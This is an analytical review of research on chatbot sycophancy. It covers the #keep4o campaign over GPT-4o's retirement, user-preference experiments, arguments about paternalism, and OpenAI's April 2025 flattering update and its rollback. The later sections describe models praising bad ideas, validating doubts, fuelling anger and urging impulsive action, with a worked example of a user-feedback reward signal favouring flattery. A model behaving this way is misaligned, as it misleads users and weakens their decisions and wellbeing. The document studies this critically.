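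A lower sycophancy score is not always an improvement either. A model that ignored what the user wanted to hear would answer Parikh's questions the same way with or without "right?", so the newest models have overshot. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that deferred less to the user also tended to defer less to a source described as reliable, so some apparent candour may be stubbornness. Users can find needless disagreement annoying too. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic quibble with correct claims, though he considers this less bad than GPT-4o's flattery.

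### Whether users caused the change

Even where flattery has declined, customers may not be the reason. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reported that two weeks before the October 2026 update, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people on the platform. A company facing such a claim has a reason to reduce flattery even if its users are content, though the timing doesn't prove that the suit prompted the update. The update also left the main model for paying subscribers unchanged, although they are the customers OpenAI has most reason to please. Cost may also have played a part, because shorter answers are cheaper to produce, which matters most for users who pay nothing.

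The trial of GPT-5 could have provided better evidence. OpenAI reported how much less sycophantic the answers were, but its sycophancy results don't show whether the people who received them came back more or less often. A company could isolate the effect of flattery by adding an instruction like Keough's to the model for half its users, then comparing how many in each group were still using it months later.

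## The view that users are entitled to the warmth they choose

Many people who prefer a warm chatbot do not think they need protection from it. They regard warmth as a real good and think adults can judge for themselves whether it helps them. They argue that calling their attachment a defect ignores what they have gained from it, and that a company owes its users a justification if it removes a valued model for their own good.

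This view is a claim about what companies ought to do, so it is compatible with either account of the market. Someone could accept that user demand favours warm models and conclude that the market is working as it should.

The most vocal supporters of this view are the users who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o. In a press release issued three days before the model left ChatGPT, the #keep4o community (2026) objected to descriptions of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering" and of its users' bond with it as an "unhealthy attachment". The campaigners wrote that the model was a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people in particular, a predictable aid to processing information and dealing with others. "We are not replacing people; we are using 4o to better engage with them," they added.

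### What users report gaining

Some users said GPT-4o helped them in a crisis. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user credited the model with helping them through "anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes another user who wrote that it had calmed them during rocket attacks. Others wanted it for their work. One Reddit user insisted that people missed GPT-4o because it was better at creative tasks and that praise had little to do with it, but agreed that deep emotional bonds with AI are harmful in the long run. thezvi was unconvinced, because the same forum had many posts from people who said they had lost a friend.

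In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) estimates how common these reasons were in 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read the posts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it as a tool, and 6% did both. "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business," wrote one user, who called losing it without notice a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

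#Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) presents the campaign's own analysis of 61,846 posts, which a language model helped to label. Among posts with a clear theme, 44% concerned the company's power over its models and 38% concerned the value of GPT-4o itself. But the most common reason users gave for keeping the model was a trusted relationship with it, so attachment is central to the campaign even by its own figures. The campaigners don't deny this attachment, but they reject the claim that it is a sign of illness.

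*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) makes the most detailed claims of benefit. It collected 645 responses through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Duchesne and Xu disclose that they belong to the campaign. Among GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Current users with such conditions rated their functioning and well-being 4.1 points higher on a ten-point scale during stable access than before they started using the model. After August 2025, when access became unreliable, their ratings fell by the same amount.

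For users without a condition, the ratings rose by 3.0 points and then fell by 3.8, ending lower than before they used the model. Anger at OpenAI may have affected these answers. Or perhaps gaining the model and then losing it left some people worse off than if they had never had it. That would strengthen the case against removing the model, but also the case that attachment to it is risky.

Duchesne and Xu compare the model's benefit with that of antidepressants, but their data can't support the comparison. Their figure, 8.4%, is the share of the variation in how much people said they improved that is associated with how heavily they said they relied on GPT-4o. Antidepressant trials compare people who received the drug with people who received a placebo, whereas everyone included in this figure had used GPT-4o.

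Some of the campaign's other figures rest on very few people. According to the press release, 47% of surveyed users reported that their therapists viewed the model positively, but that is only about 35 of the 75 people who answered a follow-up question. The campaign has also gathered more than 1,300 testimonies, and its summary lists "medication reduced or eliminated" among the benefits. This could be a sign of recovery or a danger, depending on whether a doctor agreed to the change.

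### Controlled studies of companion chatbots

Experiments provide better evidence, at least on loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), hypothesised that companion chatbots help mainly by making people feel heard, and less through conversational skills such as replying promptly and keeping track of context. The experimental results, as summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), showed that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, including in a week-long test. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

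This is good evidence that a companion chatbot can do people some good. But a week is short, and these comparisons don't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. That would take a second companion that was equally warm but more candid. Doing as well as a stranger is also a modest standard. In another study that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites, texting an AI companion every day relieved people's loneliness less than texting a peer chosen at random. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have favoured the human pairs. Which comparison matters depends on what a person would otherwise do, since someone alone at three in the morning can watch YouTube but probably can't find a peer willing to talk.

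The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to testing flattery. The sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, but didn't improve their emotional well-being.

Evidence on heavy use is less encouraging. Platformer reported that the research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that most people treated ChatGPT as ordinary software, but the heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Duchesne and Xu object that the research didn't measure people's well-being before they began using AI. The objection is fair, but without that baseline, the research can't rule out harm either. Their own survey asked about life before GPT-4o, but it relied on people's memories and took place during a protest.

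### The argument against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The liberal argument against it starts from the claim that adults are entitled to make the choices that mainly affect themselves. They usually know their own circumstances and values better than an outsider, and they live with the results. Their own good is therefore a reason to advise or warn them, but not a sufficient reason to overrule them, even when they choose badly. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in *On Liberty* (1859).

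OpenAI's chief executive has endorsed a similar principle. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" internally to mean extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". When critics attacked his plan to allow erotica a month later, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to the rules for R-rated films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.

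Altman was more cautious about attachment. In an August 2025 post quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI*, he said OpenAI would be proud if people relied heavily on ChatGPT while getting good advice and growing more satisfied with their lives over the years. It would be bad if they felt better after talking but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". Under the words in brackets, users set the standard, as a liberal would want. "Unknowingly" leaves room for the company to step in when users misjudge how they are doing by that standard.

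Mill was arguing against compulsion by the state and by society, however, and a company that stops offering a product doesn't compel anyone, just as a café isn't being paternalistic when it drops a popular cake. The campaigners say OpenAI's position is different, partly because it invited attachment when it launched GPT-4o, which Altman promoted with a reference to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. After OpenAI first tried to remove the model, Altman promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement, as the programmer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. The campaigners say thousands of users renewed subscriptions because of that promise, and OpenAI then gave them about two weeks' notice. Rivals also can't offer the same model, because OpenAI has not released it for others to run. These are good reasons for OpenAI to give proper notice and an explanation, but they don't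 oblige it to run the model forever.

### Which exceptions cover a flattering model

Opponents of paternalism usually make exceptions for minors, adults with impaired judgement, and choices that rest on deception or harm others.

The exception for minors is the least controversial. Altman puts safety ahead of freedom and privacy for teenagers, and OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages and treat anyone in doubt as under 18. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health reasons. This justifies different rules for teenagers, but not taking a model away from adults if the company can tell the two groups apart. To check ages, OpenAI may ask some adults for identification, which Altman concedes is a compromise on privacy.

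Impaired judgement is a harder case for this view. Few people object to treating users in a mental health crisis differently, which Altman also promised to do, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). People disagree about whether attachment is itself an impairment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on attachment research to interpret the protest over GPT-4o as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capabilities. It also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the model's tuning partly explains users' praise for it. But if fondness for GPT-4o counts as proof of impairment, no attached user's testimony could count in its favour. A fairer test would be whether users show separate signs of trouble, such as losing sleep or neglecting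 friends.

The exception for deception applies most directly to flattery. Mill thought a bystander could stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river. Users who ask whether a business plan is sound and get false praise are in a similar position. Those who knowingly ask for flattery have chosen it, unlike those who mistake it for an honest opinion. This mistake may be common, since most of the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* couldn't tell a highly sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. Altman's comparison with R-rated films fails here, because the rating tells viewers what to expect. The argument from autonomy is therefore much stronger for a warm tone, which anyone can see, than for sycophancy. Where a danger was uncertain, though, Mill thought it right only to warn people, which would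 favour clearly labelling sycophancy over removing it.

Harm to others is a weaker reason to override an individual's choice. Sycophantic answers made participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues less willing to apologise, but a friend who always takes your side may have the same effect, and nobody thinks that friend should be banned. Overriding the choice is clearly justified if a chatbot encourages someone to hurt another person. Milder damage that is trivial in one friendship could still justify changing the default behaviour of a product with a billion users, while letting adults ask for something else.

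### Whether the most vulnerable should set the rules

In his August post, Altman wrote that most users can keep reality and role-play apart "but a small percentage cannot". Those who think users are entitled to the warmth they choose reply that a company shouldn't set rules for all its users around the needs of the most vulnerable. They compare this to alcohol, which most countries let adults buy although some become dependent on it.

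The reply is persuasive only if the company counts both the harms and the benefits. If a model harms one user in a hundred and benefits the other 99, withdrawing it does more good than harm only when the average harm is more than 99 times the average benefit. That is plausible if the harm is psychosis or death and the benefit is a pleasant tone, but much less plausible if the benefit is as large as some disabled users describe.

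One compromise is to protect only the people at risk. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving sensitive and emotional conversations to a more cautious model, and the campaigners hated it. In Duchesne and Xu's follow-up survey of 110 people who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 93% said OpenAI's safeguards misrepresented helpful conversations as harmful. These are the people most likely to complain, but some false alarms are unavoidable when crises are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 900 people in crisis and 19,980 who are not, so about 96% of the people it interrupts are not in crisis.

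In the same follow-up, 94% of 108 respondents said they would sign a waiver accepting the risk themselves. A waiver that clearly explained flattery would partly address the worry about deception. It would do little for someone who signs while well and later loses touch with reality, and signers can't consent on behalf of the people around them.

### What a company owes the users it overrules

Many protesters saw having no say as a grievance in itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote one user quoted by Lai, and another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent". The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 14.9% of other posts. It appeared in 51.6% of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced". The campaign's press release presents these numbers as proof that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to join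 the resistance. But everyone in the sample was already posting under the hashtag, so the study can't show who joins or why.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, argues that attached users may experience a routine model change as an intervention in a relationship, yet have little authority over whether it happens. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, says people deserve at least several months' notice unless a model risks catastrophic harm. The campaign wants more than notice and has proposed that OpenAI keep GPT-4o unchanged on a separate paid plan with daily limits, so that the people who want the model cover its cost.

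The justification a company owes users depends on why it is removing the model. If it is doing so to save money, users can reasonably expect it to say so and give them time to adjust. If it claims to be protecting them, it should also show that the model harms people and explain why a warning or a safer default would not be enough.

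## Do people prefer a more sycophantic model?

Companies have a commercial reason to add flattery only if users want more of it than chatbots already give them. The results of two large experiments on this question seem to conflict. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment preferred a sycophantic model to the alternative, while participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two models.

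Both results are probably right, because the experiments compared the sycophantic model with very different alternatives. In the first, the alternative was a model that told people they had behaved badly, while in the second it was an ordinary chatbot that was already fairly agreeable.

### Agreement compared with disapproval

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and published their analysis plans beforehand. Two used four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the forum blamed the writer but GPT-4o did not. Participants imagined being the writer, read a reply that either took their side or blamed them, and wrote a message to the other person in the story. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

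The table shows how much difference the sycophantic version made, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the answer | Likelihood of returning | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemmas, with varying tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Written dilemmas, with varying supposed author | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
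| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher. They felt 25 to 62% more in the right and were 10 to 28% less willing to repair the conflict. Their stated likelihood of returning was about 13% higher. In the live chat, this was a rise from roughly 4.7 to 5.3 on the scale. Someone at either point might well return, so the increase doesn't mean 13% more people would have come back. The live chat was the closest of the three to ordinary use, and it produced the smallest effects on every measure.

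People seem to have responded much more to the verdict than to its tone. In the first experiment, half of the replies sounded warm and human and half sounded like a machine. Tone did not significantly affect how people rated the answer's quality or whether they would return. A company that made a critical chatbot friendlier might therefore not regain the ratings it lost because of the criticism. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. This raised the likelihood of returning by 0.67 points, about 70% as much as sycophancy did.

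The preference was also widespread, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured, including personality and experience with AI, significantly changed its size. But people may not have recognised that the chatbot was sycophantic. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that 7% of the people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one. Some people may have liked the sycophantic chatbot because they thought it was being fair and happened to agree with them.

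The main difficulty in interpreting these results is what the sycophantic model was compared with. For the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither was instructed to judge the case on its merits. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as a partner's annoyance that the participant had gone to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, so the disapproving chatbot was mistaken about them as well as unpleasant, and their preference for the other chatbot hardly shows a taste for flattery. The written dilemmas are less open to this objection, because the forum had judged the writer to be at fault.

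A neutral version would have helped, but it is hard to make. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, readers often took them as agreement. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether they prefer it to a balanced answer, which is the comparison that matters to a company trying to make its chatbot more candid.

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a smaller experiment at the University of Michigan, in which 482 American adults decided what to do in a hypothetical dilemma with no objectively right answer, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner. An AI response then either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Participants whose reasoning it challenged were less interested in using AI for such conversations again, and they found it more machine-like and less able to understand emotions.

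The Michigan researchers also compared people's confidence before and after the response. Agreement raised it, but disagreement didn't significantly lower it. Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt only after the response, and the Michigan result suggests that much of the gap they found came from sycophantic responses making people feel more right. It also suggests that a company that tries to fix flattery just by making its chatbot disagree more often might annoy its users without changing their minds.

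### How agreeable current models are

Whether people want more sycophancy depends partly on how much they already get. The best-known figure comes from the same paper by Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models and reported that they affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated this as "49 percent more likely". On general requests for advice, people affirmed the asker's action in 39% of cases. A relative increase of 49% would bring the models to about 58%.

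The 49% figure is almost certainly in percentage points. The paper's chart for general advice labels each model with its difference from the 39% rate at which humans affirmed users. The average difference is 48, which puts the models at about 87%. On posts that the Reddit forum had judged against the writer, the human rate was zero by construction and the models' rate was 51%, so that gap can only be expressed in percentage points. Lee (2026) reaches the same conclusion in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, based on a newspaper report that the most sycophantic model affirmed users 94% of the time, 55 points above the human average. The usual wording therefore makes the gap sound much smaller than it was.

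The 87% figure still needs some caution because it covers only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. For the median model, that was 885 of about 3,000 answers. The researchers left out the rest because human raters could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues counted every answer, and two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed users less often than humans did.

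The result for the forum posts is harder to interpret. The models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong, so random guessing would have given a rate of 50%. The actual rate of 51% clearly shows poor judgement, but the researchers would have needed to include posts in which the writer was blameless to tell flattery from guessing. When they let the models answer freely, the rate was 56%.

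If models already side with the user nearly nine times in ten when they take a stand on everyday questions, they can't agree much more often. A company that wanted a more sycophantic product would mostly have to change how its chatbot agrees, for example by adding praise or leaving out opposing arguments.

### More agreement than people already get

Conlon and Schwardmann tested this kind of increase. Each of their 1,510 participants completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after chatting for up to four minutes with one of two versions of a chatbot. The versions had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

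This sentence raised the share of arguments supporting the participant's leaning from 62% in the ordinary version to 77% in the more sycophantic version. An AI model did the counting, and human raters' scores broadly matched its scores.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers gave a random 1% of participants the chatbot they chose. People chose the same chatbot 65% of the time, but 1.5 percentage points less often when it was the more sycophantic version than when it was the ordinary one. They also rated the sycophantic version slightly lower for usefulness (by 0.07 points) and enjoyment (by 0.03 points).

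The 95% confidence interval for the result on choice runs from about three points less to almost exactly zero. This is weak evidence that people disliked sycophancy, but much stronger evidence that they did not want more of it, because the interval practically rules out a preference in that direction.

Sycophancy also mattered less than which model people were using. Half of the conversations ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and participants did not know which they had. They chose to keep GPT-5.2 about five percentage points more often than GPT-4o, although other users had campaigned to save GPT-4o. However, the conversations lasted only four minutes, so participants had no time to grow attached to it.

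The extra sycophancy also made the advice less effective. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The ordinary version of the chatbot mostly supported people's leanings but moved them away from those leanings, possibly because 38% of its arguments went the other way, and these are the arguments people are least likely to have thought of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

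To see how typical their chatbots were, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the participants' 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models. The ordinary version was more sycophantic than about 65% of them, and the more sycophantic version exceeded them all. Even if the slight, statistically insignificant rise in sycophancy since 2024 continued, the other models would take about ten years to reach that version's level.

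Companies could therefore sell a much more sycophantic chatbot than they do. They may hold back because they have found the level users like best, as the preferred-level model predicts, or because they fear bad publicity. The measurement covers only first replies to messages about these 30 tasks, so models could have become more flattering about people's private lives without changing the result.

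### The ordinary chatbot as a third option

Hall and Hart published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026 that can help to connect the two sets of results. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes it in Korean. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an ordinary one, which was a popular model with no special instructions.

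People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. People liked the ordinary chatbot about as much as the validating one, and thought about as hard when using it. Explicitly instructing the chatbot to validate people apparently added little to what it already did.

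This agrees with both of the larger experiments. People preferred validation to a challenge, which fits Cheng and colleagues' findings, and they didn't clearly prefer extra validation to the ordinary product, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had only 146 people, which is too few to rule out a modest preference for the validating version or to detect a difference as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found.

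The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral one, cover the remaining comparison. Arranged by how agreeable the alternative was, the results form a fairly consistent pattern:

| Experiment | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns what the user did | Endorses it | The more agreeable one |
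| University of Michigan | Challenges the user's reasoning | Agrees with it | The more agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral | Sycophantic | The more agreeable one |
| Hall and Hart | Ordinary product | Told to validate | Neither clearly |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | Told to build the user's confidence | The less agreeable one, slightly |

The benefit of agreeableness seems to stop at about the level of current products, but the experiments used different people and scales, so we can't locate that level precisely by comparing them.

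### Other reasons the results differ

The choice of alternative probably explains most of the disagreement, but the subject matter could also contribute. People may value reassurance after a fight with a partner much more than a compliment on how they plan to divide $3. Conlon and Schwardmann pooled all 30 tasks when they reported how people rated the chatbots, so we can't tell from those ratings whether people were more tolerant of flattery on moral questions. They found that people were less interested in talking to a chatbot about moral tasks than about other tasks, and more interested when there was a correct answer.

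Hall and Hart's results suggest that subject matter is not the main explanation, because all their participants discussed relationships and still showed no clear preference for extra validation. But their groups were small, so people may still want somewhat more flattery about personal matters than ordinary chatbots provide. That would be enough to maintain the commercial pressure to flatter users on those questions.

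The experiments also differed in what participants had to lose. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid real money, and in some, a bonus of up to $3 depended on a good answer, so participants could lose it if the chatbot held back a useful objection. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, nobody's payment depended on whether they had judged the conflict fairly. Participants could enjoy the approval without any immediate loss, much as people can when they ask a chatbot about a quarrel at home.

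A stronger manipulation also tends to produce a larger effect. Cheng and colleagues gave their two chatbots opposite instructions, and sycophancy raised quality ratings in the live chat by about 8% of the scale's range. Conlon and Schwardmann added only one sentence, and sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by about 2% of the scale's range. But that sentence made the chatbot more sycophantic than any of the 54 others, so a strong preference for more flattery should have shown up.

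Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots affect opinions on four highly polarised issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, while models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes shifted them. This result concerns people's opinions rather than which chatbot they prefer, but it suggests that experiments with exaggerated models may be a poor guide to the products people actually use.

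Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues each used one version, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants tried both. A person whom a chatbot has just condemned can't compare it with a better critic, and their rating may only reflect that the conversation was unpleasant. Trying several chatbots is more like being a customer who can switch, although most customers probably don't compare products so carefully.

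### A trial that would settle the question

None of these experiments measured what people do over months with their own money. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people would return, but people can state an intention without acting on it. Conlon and Schwardmann offered a real choice, but only about one more short conversation in a paid study that took about an hour. Even the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues was too short to show whether people tire of flattery or come to depend on it.

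A company could fill the gap by randomly giving its users one of three versions of the same model for six months: the current one, a less sycophantic one and a more sycophantic one. All three would need the same warm tone, speed and price. The less sycophantic version should give balanced answers, because a chatbot that scolds people would repeat the problem with the earlier experiments. The company would then count how many people in each group were still active and still paying. To find out whether people had moved to a rival, it would have to ask a sample of them to share records of which apps they use.

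The number of people needed is large by academic standards but small for a chatbot company. Suppose that 60% of users are still active after six months and the company wants to detect a difference of half a percentage point. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d² = 15.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.005² ≈ 150,000 people

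where p is the share still active and d is the difference to detect. Three groups make 450,000, or about one in 2,700 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The company would also have to decide in advance which users' behaviour to look at. If only one user in ten asks for personal advice, a five-point difference among those users would shrink to half a point in the overall average. The company could identify these users from their past use before the trial, recruit more of them, and report their results separately.

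If the less sycophantic version lost users, especially among people who ask for personal advice, the loss would show how many users candour drives away. If it kept as many users as the current version, companies could reduce flattery without losing business. The fear that the market rewards ever more flattery would be right only if the more sycophantic version kept the most users. The company should publish the monthly figures as well as the final one, because a version that is popular in the first month could be losing users by the sixth.

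## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a more flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users. They liked it, so the company released it to everyone. Users complained immediately, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it. Proponents of both accounts of the market can cite this episode, because users' reactions contributed first to the flattering version's release and then to its withdrawal.

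### From release to rollback

OpenAI combined several changes in the update to make better use of user feedback, improve the model's memory of earlier conversations and train it on fresher data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post published days after the release, OpenAI wrote that it had aimed for a default personality that felt "more intuitive and effective".

The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and said little about it. Altman wrote on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on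 impulse.

OpenAI staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had decided to act. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which made the model less flattering without retraining it. On Monday they began restoring the March version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version had been the default for about four days.

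### How a new reward signal tipped the balance

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also press thumbs-down because a correct answer is unwelcome, and the company acknowledged that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

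A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody touches the old one, because training responds only to the weighted total. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The primary signal P gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal T, which predicts how users will react, gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, each answer's reward is

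R = (1 − w) · P + w · T

The candid answer scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the primary signal and 0.6 lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.6 · w is larger than 0.3 · (1 − w), which happens when w is greater than one third.

OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The same arithmetic shows how changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose engineers add a second new signal that also favours flattery, scoring the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8.

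| Weight on the primary, thumbs and second new signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.675 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.575 | Candid |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.675 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested each signal separately would see the candid answer score higher both times. With both signals combined, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes similar answers more likely.

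The weight at which the thumbs signal reverses the result varies by prompt. If the primary signal separates the two answers by just 0.05, say because the question has no correct answer, the thumbs signal needs only about 8% of the weight. The result would therefore reverse at a much lower weight for personal advice than for mathematics. A company can lower the weight on users' reactions, or it can penalise flattery directly, as OpenAI later did when it trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score. In the last row of the table, a penalty of more than 0.1 on the flattering answer would make the candid one score higher again, but only if the grader recognised the flattery.

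It is uncertain how much of the April behaviour came from the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But Georgetown Law notes that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If that message caused much of the behaviour, the case is weaker evidence about user demand. The quick improvement after Sunday's prompt change doesn't prove that the system message was the cause, because a good instruction can also suppress a habit that a model learned in training. Laboratory studies can better isolate the effect of an approval signal by training otherwise similar models with and without it.

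### The decision to launch

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing models, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a sycophantic model could pass them. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company did not yet use their work in release decisions.

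The A/B test favoured the update. OpenAI wrote only that the users who tried it seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that users preferred the answers of one candidate version, known internally as HH, to those of the others and were more likely to come back to it daily. We don't know how large these differences were.

The doubts came from people who had talked to the model at length, a test OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and uses to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss. OpenAI and the newspaper's sources disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had seemed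 too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem in chat without recording it as a test result. The difference still matters, because overruling a specific warning is worse than overruling vague unease. Employees whom managers ignored may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and the company has an interest in describing them as vaguer.

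The accounts agree that OpenAI considered holding back the update, despite its good test results, because of a few experts' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The decision is good evidence that the market rewards flattery, at least when a company chooses between versions. Users' reactions favoured the more sycophantic candidate, and OpenAI gave them more weight than its experts' impressions.

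However, HH differed from its rivals in more than flattery. Engineers had also tried to make the candidates better at science, coding and intuition, so some users in the trial may have come back for better answers.

### Engagement data inside OpenAI

OpenAI was interested in how often people return well before the update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. Some colleagues objected because they judged their work by how impressive the technology was and didn't see why usage mattered.

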